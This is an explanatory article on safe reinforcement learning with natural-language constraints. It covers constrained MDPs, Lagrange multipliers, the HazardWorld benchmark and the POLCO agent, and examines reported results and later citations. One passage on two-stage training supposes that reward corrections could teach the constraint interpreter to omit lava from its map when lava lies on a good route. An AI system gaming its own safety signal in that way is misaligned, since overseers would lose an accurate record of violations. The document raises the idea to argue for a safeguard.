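# Safe reinforcement learning with natural-language constraints, from trained constraint interpreters to pretrained language and vision-language models

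## What does it take to constrain a learning agent with a sentence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a finish or a time limit. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

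Safe reinforcement learning adds rules about what an agent must not do while pursuing its goal. For example, a cleaning robot should not knock over the television, even if the television stands on the best path through the house. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. They wanted people to be able to state such rules in ordinary words rather than formulas. But a learning algorithm cannot use these words directly. It needs a number at every step, called the cost, that is positive when the agent breaks the rule.

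### Reward, cost and budget

The standard way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit, the cost budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

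Here π is the policy, E is the average over the episodes it produces, and s and a are the state and action at step t. R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the budget. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost at or below d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei omit the discount and assign a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction. A budget of 5 then allows an average of five unsafe steps per episode, so an agent that takes ten in one episode and none in the next still complies. Yang and colleagues accept the same weakness and leave stricter guarantees, such as zero violations, to future work.

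### Why a large penalty does not do the same job

A designer could drop the budget and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something forbidden, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine never changes and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

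Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on the size of a fixed penalty. Their simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a narrower safe zone. It accumulated massive penalties when the penalty coefficient was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when the coefficient was 5. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which large penalties destabilize training or produce an agent that avoids lava by staying still.

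A coefficient also has no meaning that a person could check. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it sets a trade-off between two quantities, while the requirement is a level for one of them. In an example they replicate, it takes seven full training runs to find a coefficient that leaves a neural network with half its weights. They also worry about accountability, because raising a budget from zero to three visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they grant that penalties may suit preferences better.

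This is partly a tuning problem, but some problems have no right coefficient. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example, adapted here by adding numbers and replacing its second reward with a cost. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only its first move counts. From the left, crossing to the right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying gives neither. Starting on the right gives a reward of 1 at no cost. Suppose the budget for average cost is 0.25. Always crossing has an average cost of 0.75, which is over the budget, and never crossing leaves the budget unused. The best policy is to cross at random with probability 1/3 when starting on the left.

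If a fixed penalty λ replaces the budget, crossing is worth 1 − λ. The agent always crosses if λ is below 1 and never crosses if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, the agent is indifferent and has no reason to prefer a crossing rate of one in three.

### A penalty that moves

The usual remedy is to let the penalty change during training. The learner maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, follows the violations. Achiam and colleagues give the standard update, which in slightly different symbols is

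$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where J_C is the average cost per episode under the current policy and α is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, which is a good way to think about it.

Suppose the budget is 5 unsafe steps, the policy currently averages 12, the multiplier is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05. The new multiplier is 0.2 + 0.05 × (12 − 5) = 0.55. Suppose also that each step of a shortcut across lava brings 0.5 in extra reward. Before the update, a lava step added a net 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the shortcut was worth taking. After the update, it adds 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, and the agent begins to walk around the lava. If the average then drops to 3 unsafe steps, the multiplier falls to 0.55 + 0.05 × (3 − 5) = 0.45, and the shortcut is worth taking again.

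That last step is a weakness of the method. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the cost and the multiplier swinging up and down throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step with each other. The plain update only accumulates past violations, so it reacts late. They damped the swings by adding two terms from control engineering, one for the current size of the violation and one for how fast the cost is changing.

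A high starting multiplier makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task, and a high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation, according to the guidance in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark. For a fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as cost exceeds the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this jump with a smooth response.

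A moving multiplier does not fully solve the two-state problem either, because at any moment it is still a fixed penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No weighting of the rewards singles out a policy that does so. If the multipliers keep moving, the agent's behavior over time satisfies the requirements, but one cannot stop updating them and keep the current policy. The paper's solution is to feed the multipliers to the policy as an extra input and keep updating them after training.

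Three algorithms recur in the work on language constraints.

- PPO-Lagrangian combines the moving multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks, at each update, for the step that most improves reward while estimated cost stays within budget, and computes its multiplier afresh every time.
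- Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes a step that improves reward with no regard to cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the budget.

Published comparisons disagree about which of these algorithms works best. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs close to the limit while a Lagrangian method over- and under-corrected. OpenAI later found Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" on Safety Gym. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, reported that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four control tasks. The ranking is probably secondary for the language problem, because all three algorithms take the cost as given and will limit the wrong quantity if the cost is wrong.

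### What to do and what not to do

In Safety Gym, the ground-truth cost comes from a hand-coded rule that uses the simulator's exact object positions and returns 1 when the robot touches something it should not. Ray and colleagues address the objection that designers who make mistakes in reward functions will also make them in cost functions, so constraints merely move the problem. They reply that people can teach a system its costs through data, just as they can teach it rewards, and that prohibitions may be easier to learn and reuse than goals.

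An instruction, such as "bring me the cup", defines the task, while a constraint, such as "stay off the carpet", rules out certain behavior whatever the task is. The agent must still learn how to earn reward within that constraint. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, while a cost function for not hitting people is relevant to both. This is the main reason to hope that a system could learn to read prohibitions once and use that ability across tasks.

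Everyday instructions sometimes combine a goal with a constraint. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work with commands like "go past the house by the right side of the apple", which include both a destination and a restriction on the route.

### From the sentence to the number

Once the rule is a sentence, the cost depends on the text as well as on the state and action. Yang and colleagues write it as C(s, a, x), where x is the text. The budget becomes a function of x too, since a sentence can permit, say, five steps on lava. This is the formulation behind their benchmark HazardWorld and their agent POLCO. Any system that fills in C from a sentence has to get through four steps:

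1. Parse the sentence: work out what it forbids, and under which conditions.
2. Find the things it refers to in the observation.
3. Decide whether the agent has broken the rule.
4. Pass a number to the learner.

Yang and colleagues use the rule "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" and set a formal version beside it, which in lightly simplified notation reads

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \text{lava}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no earlier } s_{t'} \in \text{water}] \;=\; 0$$

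Each **1** equals one if the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise. The product is therefore one exactly when the agent stands in lava and has not yet been in water. The constraint requires these products to sum to zero over the episode.

A parser has to extract several details from this nine-word constraint. The sentence mentions two places but forbids only one, and "before" means that the ban ends once the agent has been in the water. If "before" were replaced with "after", the ban would begin at that point instead. The sentence also doesn't require the agent to visit the water, so an agent that avoids both places fully complies.

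Next, the agent has to find the lava. The formula assumes this step is already done, because the simulator can look up whether "s is in lava" is true. An agent with a camera has to recognize lava from orange pixels, and it may see only part of the scene.

The third step needs memory. A view of the agent standing in lava is not enough to settle whether it has broken the rule, as a short invented episode shows:

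| Step | Agent stands on | In water earlier? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | no | 0 |
| 2 | lava | no | 1 |
| 3 | floor | no | 0 |
| 4 | water | no | 0 |
| 5 | lava | yes | 0 |

Steps 2 and 5 can look identical, so a cost labeler (any model that reads a rule and an observation and outputs a cost) with no record of the past would have to give them the same cost. If it penalizes both, the agent learns to avoid lava forever, which is safe but stricter than the rule. If it penalizes neither, the rule has no effect on what the agent learns.

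In the last step, the learner receives only a 1 or a 0, with a budget of zero. Misreading the word "before", mistaking a patch of orange carpet for lava and forgetting a visit to the water can each make that number wrong, and the update for λ cannot distinguish between these errors.

### The pretrained parts

The first systems trained small networks from scratch to perform these steps. Later systems mostly use models pretrained on large collections of text and images, and often keep them frozen, meaning their weights don't change for the new task.

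Much of this borrowing relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar content lies close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b when they are drawn as arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same. A high score suggests related content, but it doesn't show that the agent has broken a rule.

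A pretrained language model is a network trained on a very large body of text, typically to predict missing or upcoming words. Some turn a sentence into an embedding and others write text in reply, and either kind can help with parsing. A model that reads only text cannot see the lava, so something else has to describe the scene to it in words.

OpenAI trained CLIP on a huge number of captioned images to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, so it can score how well any sentence fits any picture. Some later systems use these scores to build a safety score for camera images. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution that such training does not directly determine how accurately a robot's policy will locate the relevant object. That gap is important for rules about distance or contact.

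Other vision-language models take an image and a question, such as "Is the robot touching the vase?", and answer in text. One way to build them, which Gao and colleagues describe for PaLM-E, is to convert visual information into the same kind of input sequence the language model already uses for words. A single model of this type can attempt the first three steps at once, and a few lines of code can then convert a "yes" answer to 1.

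A vision-language-action policy, such as OpenVLA, also takes in images and text, but it outputs robot actions. Its text input is normally an instruction. It is the policy to be constrained rather than the cost labeler, so training it under a budget still requires a separate source for the cost.

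## How did the first systems turn a rule into a map of forbidden places?

Perhaps the simplest way to turn a written rule into a number is to train a second network to judge whether the agent has broken it. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) did this in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*. They used MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds where an agent moves from tile to tile. Their constraint checker takes in the agent's recent states and the rule, and outputs whether there was a violation. A violation changes the agent's reward, and the agent learns from that reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the checker with supervised learning, which means fitting a network to examples labeled with the right answer.

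The constraint sentences came from templates. With a made-up template such as "do not touch the ___", a network that picks out the word in the blank has learned most of what it needs to. Prakash and colleagues presented the work at an AI safety workshop in New York in February 2020. They were motivated by the fact that writing a reward function that also keeps an agent safe takes expertise and often has to be redone for a new task, whereas most people can easily say what an agent should not do. They report that their agents solved tasks while following the constraints and could transfer these skills to other tasks.

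Yang and colleagues had a similar motive, but objected that turning the checker's verdicts into negative rewards brings back the problem of tuning a penalty within the reward. They wanted a separate cost that a constrained algorithm could keep below a limit. The checker's verdicts also come only after the agent has acted. Their agent, POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), instead converts the sentence into a map of the forbidden cells in view, which the policy can use when choosing where to go.

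### HazardWorld

Yang and colleagues knew of no existing benchmark for agents that obey written constraints, so they built HazardWorld. Its grid version is a square of 13 by 13 cells, including the surrounding walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it sees only a 7 by 7 patch of its surroundings. The map contains a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, along with scattered patches of lava, water and grass.

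Each episode has a new random map and one sentence that determines which terrain is dangerous. Stepping on grass incurs a cost of 1 if the sentence forbids grass and no cost if it forbids lava. An agent therefore has to use the text to do well, because it can't rely on memorizing that lava is bad.

The sentences express three kinds of rule. The counts in this table come from a preprint of the paper, and crowdworkers wrote the examples.

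| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | number of visits to a terrain | "You can get in lava, but only once." | 432 |
| Relational | distance from a terrain | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" | 262 |
| Sequential | a terrain that becomes dangerous after some event | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." | 290 |

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a description and a picture of the world, the name of a dangerous block, and either a number of visits, a minimum distance, or a "trigger block" that makes the other block dangerous. The worker then had to tell a friend what she could or could not do. The prompt did not fix the wording, and the answers varied widely. One worker wrote that the friend had special shoes for walking on lava, and another gave grass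 an explosion radius of three. Some answers were useless ("asdf", "move foreward"), and the team removed these with a keyword script and a manual check. The dataset cost about $1,500.

That left 984 texts for the grid, averaging a little over nine words each, with a vocabulary of 526 words. The texts differ mostly in phrasing. A budgetary prompt combined one of three terrains with a number from 0 to 5, which makes only 18 rules, so the 432 budgetary texts average about 24 wordings per rule. The categories also overlap a little. One text filed as sequential allows a single walk on lava, after which lava causes harm, which is the same as a budget of one. The text probably came from a prompt in which lava was both the trigger and the danger.

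Yang and colleagues paired 787 of these texts with 10,000 random maps for training and kept 197 for evaluation on 5,000 other maps. The evaluation also changes the task, so that picking up the key loses 3 points instead of earning 3. But the set of possible rules stays the same, so each evaluation sentence is a new wording of a rule that could already have appeared in training.

The robot version runs in OpenAI's Safety Gym. A small robot earns 4 points for driving to a goal area and receives a cost of 1 for bumping into whatever the sentence forbids. The obstacles are puddles (which Safety Gym calls hazards), vases, pillars, buttons, and moving cubes called gremlins. The robot receives 109 numbers rather than a camera image, including its location, its velocity, and simulated lidar readings of the distance to objects. Crowdworkers wrote 2,381 texts for this version, split into 1,905 for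 training and 476 for evaluation. Many describe objects by appearance, as in "Do not enter the blue square." The evaluation maps have four extra goal areas, which raises the maximum reward to 20.

### From sentence to mask

POLCO consists of two networks. The constraint interpreter, a cost labeler trained from scratch, takes in the sentence and the current view and outputs a constraint mask and a budget. The policy network uses these outputs to choose an action.

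The interpreter begins with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the sentence one word at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. After the last word, the memory holds a summary of the sentence. In the grid version, this summary is only five numbers long, far shorter than the embeddings of pretrained language models.

The view describes the contents of each of its 49 cells with three numbers rather than pixels, so the network doesn't have to recognize lava from its color. POLCO adds the same five sentence numbers to every cell, giving each cell eight numbers. A convolutional layer then applies the same small filter at every position of the grid, combining each cell with its neighbors. Further layers turn the result into the probability that each cell is forbidden.

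During training, the interpreter has a correct mask to compare these probabilities with. Write y for the correct value of a cell, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and ŷ for the predicted probability. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\,y_{ij}\log \hat y_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat y_{ij})\Big]$$

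Training averages this sum over many pairs of views and sentences. For a lava cell under a lava rule, only the first term counts. If the network gives that cell a probability of 0.9, the cell adds 0.105 to the sum. If it gives 0.1, the cell adds 2.303, about 22 times as much. This steep penalty is useful because most cells in a view are harmless. If three of the 49 cells are forbidden, a network that marks nothing is still right about the other 46, but the three it misses add heavily to the sum.

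A separate LSTM takes the same sentence as input, without the grid, and predicts the budget h, the number of visits the rule allows. Its loss is the squared error (h − ĥ)², where ĥ is the prediction. If the rule allows 5 visits, predicting 4.8 gives a loss of 0.04 and predicting 3 gives a loss of 4.

In the preprint, the budget for relational and sequential rules is always zero, so any entry into a forbidden cell counts as a violation. Only the mask can therefore represent the distance in a relational rule. If the rule is to stay more than two steps away from water, a useful mask has to mark the floor near the water as well as the water itself, which is harder to learn than matching the word "water" to water cells.

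### A worked example

Suppose the rule is that the agent may walk on lava at most five times. The view contains three lava cells (L), one water cell (W) and one grass cell (G), and the agent has already crossed lava twice. If the interpreter gets everything right, the constraint mask and a second grid, the budget mask, look like this:

```
view               constraint mask     budget mask
. . . . . . .      0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0  0  0  0  0  0  0
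. . . . W . .      0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0  0  0  0  0  0  0
. . L L . . .      0 0 1 1 0 0 0       0  0 -3 -3  0  0  0
. . . L . . .      0 0 0 1 0 0 0       0  0  0 -3  0  0  0
. G . . . . .      0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0  0  0  0  0  0  0
. . . . . . .      0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0  0  0  0  0  0  0
. . . . . . .      0 0 0 0 0 0 0       0  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

The water and grass cells get zeros because this rule doesn't concern them. The lava cells get ones even though the agent may still enter them, because the constraint mask for a budgetary rule marks the cells that use up the budget. The budget mask records how much of the budget is left. It holds the total cost so far minus the predicted budget in each marked cell, here 2 − 5 = −3, and zero everywhere else.

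A third crossing changes the −3 in the lava cells to −2, a fifth brings it to 0, and a sixth to +1. At 0, the budget mask alone no longer distinguishes lava from floor, even though the next step onto lava would break the rule. The constraint mask still distinguishes them, so the policy network needs both grids.

The policy network takes five numbers for each cell in the view: the original three plus one from each of the two masks. Convolutional and dense layers compress these into a short vector. Yang and colleagues noticed that the budget signal could weaken in the convolutional layers, so they feed in the predicted budget again right after those layers. The final layers output a probability for each of the four moves, and the agent samples one.

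This second copy of the budget is rounded down to a whole number, so a small underestimate lowers it by a whole crossing. If the interpreter predicted 4.8 instead of 5, the budget mask would hold −2.8 and the policy network would also receive a 4. A small overestimate, such as 5.3, would still become a 5.

The policy also needs a running count of crossings. The simulator doesn't supply one during evaluation, so POLCO uses the predicted mask and the agent's movements, adding one whenever the agent steps into a marked cell. An error in the mask can therefore make the count wrong too. If the interpreter fails to mark a lava cell, the policy has no warning about it, and stepping on it doesn't reduce the remaining budget.

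The policy network receives the rule only as 49 mask values and one budget. One advantage is that only the interpreter has to handle new wordings, because two wordings that produce the same mask and budget look identical to the policy. Yang and colleagues also point out that an agent under several rules at once can add the masks together, whereas earlier safe reinforcement learning algorithms would need retraining for each combination.

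A map of forbidden places can't express some rules, such as "Move slowly near the vase", which restricts how the agent moves. The preprint defines constraints as restrictions on states, which matches what a mask can represent.

### Rules that switch on

A sequential rule requires a map that changes during the episode. For example, if the rule forbids walking on water after walking on grass, the mask should start empty, even if water is visible. Once the agent has stepped on grass, every visible water cell should change to 1 and stay that way.

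The interpreter described so far can't do this, because it computes the mask from only the sentence and the current view. For sequential rules, Yang and colleagues add another LSTM just before the mask output. This one processes the agent's views over time rather than the words of a sentence, so its memory can record that the agent has been on grass. The network has to learn from examples which events to store.

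The mask solves the problem from the previous section, where two steps onto lava looked identical but only the first broke the rule. The lava is marked with ones in the mask for the first step and zeros in the mask for the second, so the policy network can treat the steps differently without its own memory.

Only the sequential version has the extra memory. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues trained a separate interpreter for each of the three kinds of rule, so each sentence has to be classified before the right interpreter can process it. In HazardWorld, the prompts given to the crowdworkers had already determined the kind of rule. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, treat this requirement as a serious limitation of the earlier methods and set out to handle every kind of rule with a single model.

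### Training in two stages

In the first stage, an agent moves at random while the system records each view with the episode's sentence. The preprint describes 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The simulator provides the correct mask for each view and the correct budget for each sentence, and the interpreter learns to predict them. Yang and colleagues report that the interpreter converges fairly quickly and needs less data than reinforcement learning.

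In the second stage, the agent learns the task, and the interpreter now gives the learner a cost of 1 whenever the agent steps into a cell that the predicted mask marks as forbidden. The agent trains with PCPO, which makes 2,500 updates on batches of 10,000 steps. That is about 25 million steps, roughly 25 times the experience used to train the interpreter.

Random wandering is unsafe because the agent sometimes walks onto lava, and the published learning curves include these early violations. They are harmless in a gridworld, but this stage would be the main concern on a physical robot.

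The two networks could in principle be trained together, because the whole system is differentiable and errors in the final action can be propagated back through the policy network to the interpreter. Yang and colleagues give two reasons against this. Learning to interpret English from scratch using only reward and cost would take a lot of data and computation. And while the interpreter is still bad, the policy would be optimizing against inaccurate masks and budgets, a problem they say they observed in their experiments.

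A third plausible danger is that corrections from the reward, if they reached the interpreter, could train it to leave lava off the map whenever lava lies on a good route. Training the interpreter first, on correct masks, rules this out because the reward then cannot affect how the system interprets the rule.

Because the interpreter is trained separately, it can also be reused unchanged when the task changes and the policy has to learn new routes. In the main evaluation, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the new rewards with no cost signal from the simulator. POLCO mostly earned more reward with fewer violations than the comparison systems.

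### The robot version has no map

In the robot version of POLCO, the interpreter predicts which of the five kinds of obstacle a rule is about instead of producing a constraint mask. The system then looks up a fixed code for that kind, a list of zeros with a single 1. If the order is puddle, vase, pillar, button, gremlin, then a rule about vases becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). POLCO combines this code with the robot's 109 sensor numbers, the predicted budget and the current state of the budget, and passes them all to the policy network.

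In the robot task, the interpreter only has to assign each rule one of five labels, one for each kind of object. This isn't trivial, because a crowdworker may write "dark blue circles" without using the word "hazard". The simulated lidar, not the interpreter, gives the distances to the objects, and the policy learns through trial and error how to steer when the interpreter outputs the code for vases. A sixth kind of object, such as a power cable, has no code, so even an interpreter that read a rule about it correctly could only output one of the five existing codes.

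It is also not obvious how the system passes on a rule's finer details. One of the robot texts sets a minimum distance of three feet from all the dark blue circles. Yang and colleagues list inputs for the kind of obstacle and the budget, but none specifically for a distance.

They did sketch a way to restore the map for camera images, but left it to future work. A separate program would draw a box around each object in the picture, and the mask would contain ones inside the boxes of forbidden objects. This would have required a program that could already find the objects, whereas the gridworld provided their locations directly.

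### Where the labels came from

Later papers often describe POLCO as a system that did not use the simulator's ground-truth cost. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, write that the checker of Prakash and colleagues needed ground-truth cost for its training, while POLCO's method "did not require ground-truth cost". Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, go further and say that POLCO's interpreter learned to identify the relevant entities "without explicit supervision".

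This is wrong about the interpreter, which is trained using the ground-truth cost function. Yang and colleagues state that they obtain the target masks from the violations in each random episode and from "the cost specification C", which is that same function. The correct budgets come from the same sources. The preprint states more directly that the method requires pre-training "with ground-truth constraint maps".

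The mistake is easy to make because the published paper says in brackets, in its description of the second stage, that "ground-truth C is not used". This is true of that stage, where the policy learns from the interpreter's predictions, but someone who reads only that passage could well conclude that the whole system managed without the true cost. Lou and colleagues don't seem entirely settled on the point, since their introduction describes POLCO's model as "trained in a supervised fashion". Dong and colleagues correctly write that the approach involves "labeling hazardous items artificially in every observation".

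POLCO arguably used more supervision than the checker did. A checker needs one label for each stretch of behavior it judges, while POLCO's interpreter gets 49 labels for every view, plus a budget for every sentence. A million random steps produce as many as 49 million labeled cells. A short program can label them without human help by comparing the gridworld simulator's record of each cell with the rule behind the sentence. For a robot with a camera, human annotators or another trained model would have to provide the same labels.

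The sentences in HazardWorld were free-form, written by people with no template to follow. Lou and colleagues say that earlier systems could only handle structured or fixed-form language, and Wang and colleagues say that POLCO assumes structured language patterns, but that description better suits the templates of Prakash and colleagues. A small LSTM may still cope poorly with sentences unlike those in its training set.

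So an expert still had to write the cost function, but with POLCO they don't have to write a new one for every sentence or task. Once the interpreter is trained, a new wording of a known rule or a new set of rewards needs no new code, but a new kind of hazard or rule requires new ground-truth masks and more training. Yang and colleagues named training without explicit labels as a direction for future work, and the preprint suggests pretrained language models such as BERT as one way to rely less on the ground-truth maps.

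## What did the early experiments show about generalization?

An agent that obeys written rules in one test may fail in another, depending on what has changed since training. The new test may include a familiar rule in different words, lava in a different place, or a ban on something the agent has never encountered. New wording mostly tests the part of the system that parses text, while a new layout mostly tests the policy, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. The table lists eight kinds of change and whether HazardWorld tested them.

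| Change since training | Example | Tested in HazardWorld? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a known rule | "Lava is off limits" instead of "Do not touch lava" | Yes, with 197 new texts for the grid and 476 for the robot |
| New layout | Lava in different cells | Yes |
| New reward | The key loses 3 points instead of earning 3 | Yes |
| Several rules at once | A lava rule and a water rule in the same episode | Yes, in the grid |
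| New combination of known parts | A limit of four visits to grass, after training on limits of four only for lava and water | No |
| New hazard type | A rule about ice | No |
| New rule structure | "Move slowly near the vase" | No |
| New kind of observation | Camera images instead of labeled cells | No |

### What the split held back

Yang and colleagues randomly split the texts 80/20 into training and evaluation sets. Each training text for the grid appeared with about 13 maps on average, and each evaluation text with about 25 new ones, so memorizing sentences or maps would not have helped an agent much.

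But an agent could do well without working out an unfamiliar rule, because almost every evaluation sentence had paraphrases in the training set. With about 24 wordings for a budgetary rule, the chance that a random split puts them all in the evaluation set is less than one in 10¹⁶. With five wordings, it is about one in 3,000. A harder split would have removed, say, every training text that allows four visits to grass, so that the interpreter had to combine "four" from the lava texts with "grass" from other texts. A still harder split would have removed every mention of grass from the training texts.

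The change of reward was also fairly mild. In the grid, the best plan changed from collecting all three objects to skipping the key, while the terrain and its dangers worked as before.

During this evaluation, the interpreter stayed fixed and the policy adapted to the new reward without the ground-truth cost. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether anything replaced that cost, but POLCO can compute a substitute from its predicted mask. This is an advantage of the separate interpreter, since a network without one can't compute that substitute.

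### POLCO against a fused network

The main baseline was Constraint-Fusion, a network that compresses the view and the sentence into separate lists of numbers, joins them, and outputs an action. It has about as many parameters as POLCO but no mask and no explicit budget. Yang and colleagues trained one copy with PCPO, the constrained algorithm that POLCO also uses, and another with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which maximizes reward and ignores constraints. The third baseline was an agent that moves randomly.

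The experiments measured average reward and excess violations, meaning the average cost above the budget. On the new grid tasks, POLCO earned more reward and had fewer excess violations than all three comparison agents. The constrained fusion network broke more rules and in most cases barely learned the task. On the robot, POLCO did better in most cases but not all. When budgetary rules set a budget of zero, the reward-only network earned the most reward but had very large violations. The robot that acted at random had few violations because random forces hardly moved it.

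The final paper presents these results as bar charts with no printed values or error bars. The preprint has numbers for an easier test that uses new texts and maps but keeps the original reward, so the maximum is 6 points. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the excess violations, with a budget of zero.

| Agent | Budgetary | Relational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.2 / 17.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
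| Fusion network, reward only | 3.6 / 12.1 | 2.2 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Fusion network, constrained | 0.5 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 11.3 |
| POLCO's network, reward only | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
| POLCO's network, fixed penalty | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

POLCO has the best balance of reward and safety on all three rule types, but its results differ a lot between them. On budgetary and sequential rules, it collected most of the available reward with one or two violations per episode. On relational rules, it earned 1.1 points, barely more than the random walk, so it seems to have stayed safe largely by collecting very little reward. The fixed-penalty agent shows the same pattern on two of the three rule types, and this failure motivated the use of separate budgets.

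The two fusion rows in the sequential column look odd because the agent that ignored constraints had no violations and no reward, while the constrained agent had 11.3 violations. The preprint doesn't explain this and may have swapped the rows.

With limits of 0, 2 and 4 visits, POLCO's excess was 1.9, 0.3 and −1.1, where a negative value means that it stayed under the limit. It therefore made about 1.9, 2.3 and 2.9 visits per episode, so raising the limit from 0 to 4 added only about one visit. The constrained fusion network made 4.0, 4.3 and 4.2 visits, which suggests that the number in the sentence did not affect its behavior.

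### What "11x" and "1.8x" compare

The abstract of the final paper reports rewards up to 11 times higher and violations lower by a factor of 1.8, or about 44% fewer excess violations. Each figure is a ratio between POLCO's average and a baseline's average, but Yang and colleagues do not say which pair of bars gives either ratio, and the two may involve different baselines or rule types. Both are probably best cases, since the introduction has "up to 1.8x" where the abstract has "by 1.8x".

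The larger ratio is mainly due to a baseline that earned almost nothing. In the preprint's results table, POLCO earned 5.0 points on budgetary rules, which was most of the reward, while the constrained fusion network earned 0.5, a factor of ten. Against the reward-only fusion network, the factor is 1.4. The preprint's headline result was instead that returns were six to seven times higher, with 76% fewer violations on average.

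### Was it the separation that helped?

Yang and colleagues conclude that "modularity enables reuse", and their transfer test gives this some support. The interpreter produced usable masks for new wordings while the policy learned new routes, whereas the fused network failed the same test. A plausible reason is that a fused network uses the same weights to interpret the rule and to earn reward, so fine-tuning on a new reward can overwrite what it learned about both.

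However, the two systems differ in more than modularity. When neither had to obey any rule, POLCO's network earned 5.7 points on the budgetary maps and the fusion network earned 3.6. The fusion network was therefore worse at collecting objects, and Yang and colleagues say that it is harder to optimize. So part of the gap in the constrained results is probably unrelated to understanding sentences.

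The interpreter also received far more supervision, from labeled masks, while the fusion network had to learn what each sentence meant by trial and error. A fairer baseline would have been a fusion network that also learned to predict those masks as a side task. Without one, the experiment can't separate the benefit of modularity from the benefit of extra labels.

Later evidence suggests that a policy combining text and observations in one network can use a sentence summary when it is trained with the correct cost. Lou and colleagues gave a policy on HazardWorld maps a sentence summary from a small LSTM, along with the ground-truth cost during training, and it performed very well. This wasn't a test of transfer, because a pretrained language model had first shortened the sentences, there were only 20 constraints, and the reward did not change after training.

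### How well did the interpreter read?

The preprint tests the interpreter separately on held-out texts and compares it with a rule-based reader, which uses the words in a sentence to estimate which terrain the sentence forbids.

| Measure | Reader | Budgetary | Relational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask cells correct | POLCO | 96.06% | 81.46% | 91.84% |
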